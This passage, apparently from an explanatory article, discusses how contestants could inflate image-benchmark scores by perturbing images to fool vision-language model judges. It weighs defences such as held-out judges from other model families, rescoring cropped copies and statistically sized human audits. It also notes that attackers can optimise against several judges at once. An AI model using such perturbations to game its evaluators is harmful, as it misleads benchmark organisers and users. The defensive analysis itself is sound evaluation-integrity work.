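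Rank correlations are even less sensitive to a single cheat. Q-Judger's ranking of the 18 generators has a correlation of 0.92 with experts' rankings. Suppose a manipulated submission jumps from ninth place to second, pushing seven others down by one. With dᵢ for the number of places that generator i moves, Spearman's formula gives

1 − 6 × (d₁² + … + d₁₈²) / (18 × (18² − 1)) = 1 − 6 × (49 + 7) / 5,814 ≈ 0.94

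so the new ranking would still correlate at 0.94 with the old one. A judge could keep an impressive correlation with experts while one contestant gained seven places unfairly.

### What organisers can do

The most direct protection is for the organisers to generate the images themselves, so that contestants cannot edit the files. This requires computing time or service fees. Qwen-Image-Bench, with 18 generators and 1,000 prompts in two languages, needed at least 36,000 images. Keeping some prompts secret would stop the operator of a closed service from preparing for them, but only until the organisers first send them to the service.

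Organisers could also keep the judge secret or change it from time to time. Either defence works only if the attacker can't guess the model's family, given how well perturbations transferred from the smaller Qwen to the larger one. Secrecy also stops honest contestants from reproducing their scores or finding the judge's mistakes. Rotation makes old and new scores hard to compare, unless the organisers rescore every past submission. In *UEval* (2026), a benchmark of answers that combine text and pictures, three strong judges gave consistent scores to the same answers, while other models gave very different ones. Few models may therefore be interchangeable as judges, which would make a secret one easier to guess.

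Organisers can keep the main judge public if they also score submissions with a held-out judge from another model family. On T2I-CompBench++, the same perturbed pictures gained 11.2 points with Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the judge and 0.7 with GPT-5. That difference should stand out if honest submissions get similar relative scores from both judges, as they sometimes do. In *Blending Concepts* (2026), a benchmark of visual metaphors, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-5.4 ranked 11 generators almost identically, with correlations of 0.991 on multiple-choice questions and 0.936 on ratings. GPT-5.4 gave somewhat higher ratings overall, so organisers should compare the gap between each generator's two scores with the usual gap, not with zero.

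A small disagreement between judges doesn't show that a generator cheated. In Zheng and colleagues' ranking, the generators in fourth to sixth place are within 1.3 points of each other, so switching judges could reorder them as easily as cheating could. Zheng and colleagues also found that judges agreed much more when they answered checklists than when they gave overall scores. Checklists should therefore make cheating easier to detect with a held-out judge, although they consist of the yes-or-no questions that Wang and colleagues' attack targets.

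The held-out judge has to be built on a different type of model from the judge it checks. When Hong and colleagues trained a generator on HPSv2, both the reward and the LAION aesthetic score rose, while measures of how well the images matched their prompts fell. HPSv2 and the LAION predictor both use CLIP, so an organiser who checked one against the other would have missed the problem. An attacker who expects a second judge can also optimise against several models at once.

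Operators can rescore slightly cropped or compressed copies of the images and flag contestants whose averages drop unusually far. This needs no second model, but each extra copy adds another full round of judging, and the check would probably still miss adaptive attacks.

### How many images a human audit needs

People who rate the submitted images directly are hard to fool with changes they can barely see. For each audited image, the organisers subtract the human score from the judge's score. If these differences have a standard deviation s, the average over n randomly chosen images has a standard error of s/√n. For a bias b to equal two standard errors, the audit needs

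n = (2s / b)²

Assuming a spread of 20 points, a bias of 5 requires (40/5)² = 64 images. A bias of 4.6 would require 76, and a bias of 0.7 about 3,270. An audit with a modest number of images can therefore protect the larger gaps on a leaderboard, but not places separated by a fraction of a point.

With 64 images, organisers who raise an alarm when the measured bias exceeds two standard errors will miss even a 5-point bias about half the time by chance. Catching it 80% of the time takes about 130 images.

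The calculation also assumes that the organisers know how the judge's scores normally differ from people's. GPT-4o, for instance, scored many unedited pictures far lower than human annotators did, and when a judge normally scores low, an inflated score can go unnoticed. Organisers can account for this by auditing other generators too and comparing the gaps between judge and human scores. With two generators and equal samples, each generator needs 128 images for a 5-point difference to equal two standard errors, because both averages are uncertain.

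Testing more contestants also makes a false alarm more likely. With 18 honest contestants and a two-standard-error threshold, there is about a one-in-three chance that luck alone will make at least one score look inflated. An alarm should lead to a larger audit of fresh images before anyone makes an accusation.

The audit would need few human ratings compared with what some benchmarks already use. Auditing 130 images from each of 18 generators, with three raters per image, takes 7,020 ratings. Li, Hu and colleagues collected at least three expert reviews for each of more than 130,000 images to train Q-Judger, so the audit would add less than 2% to their total.
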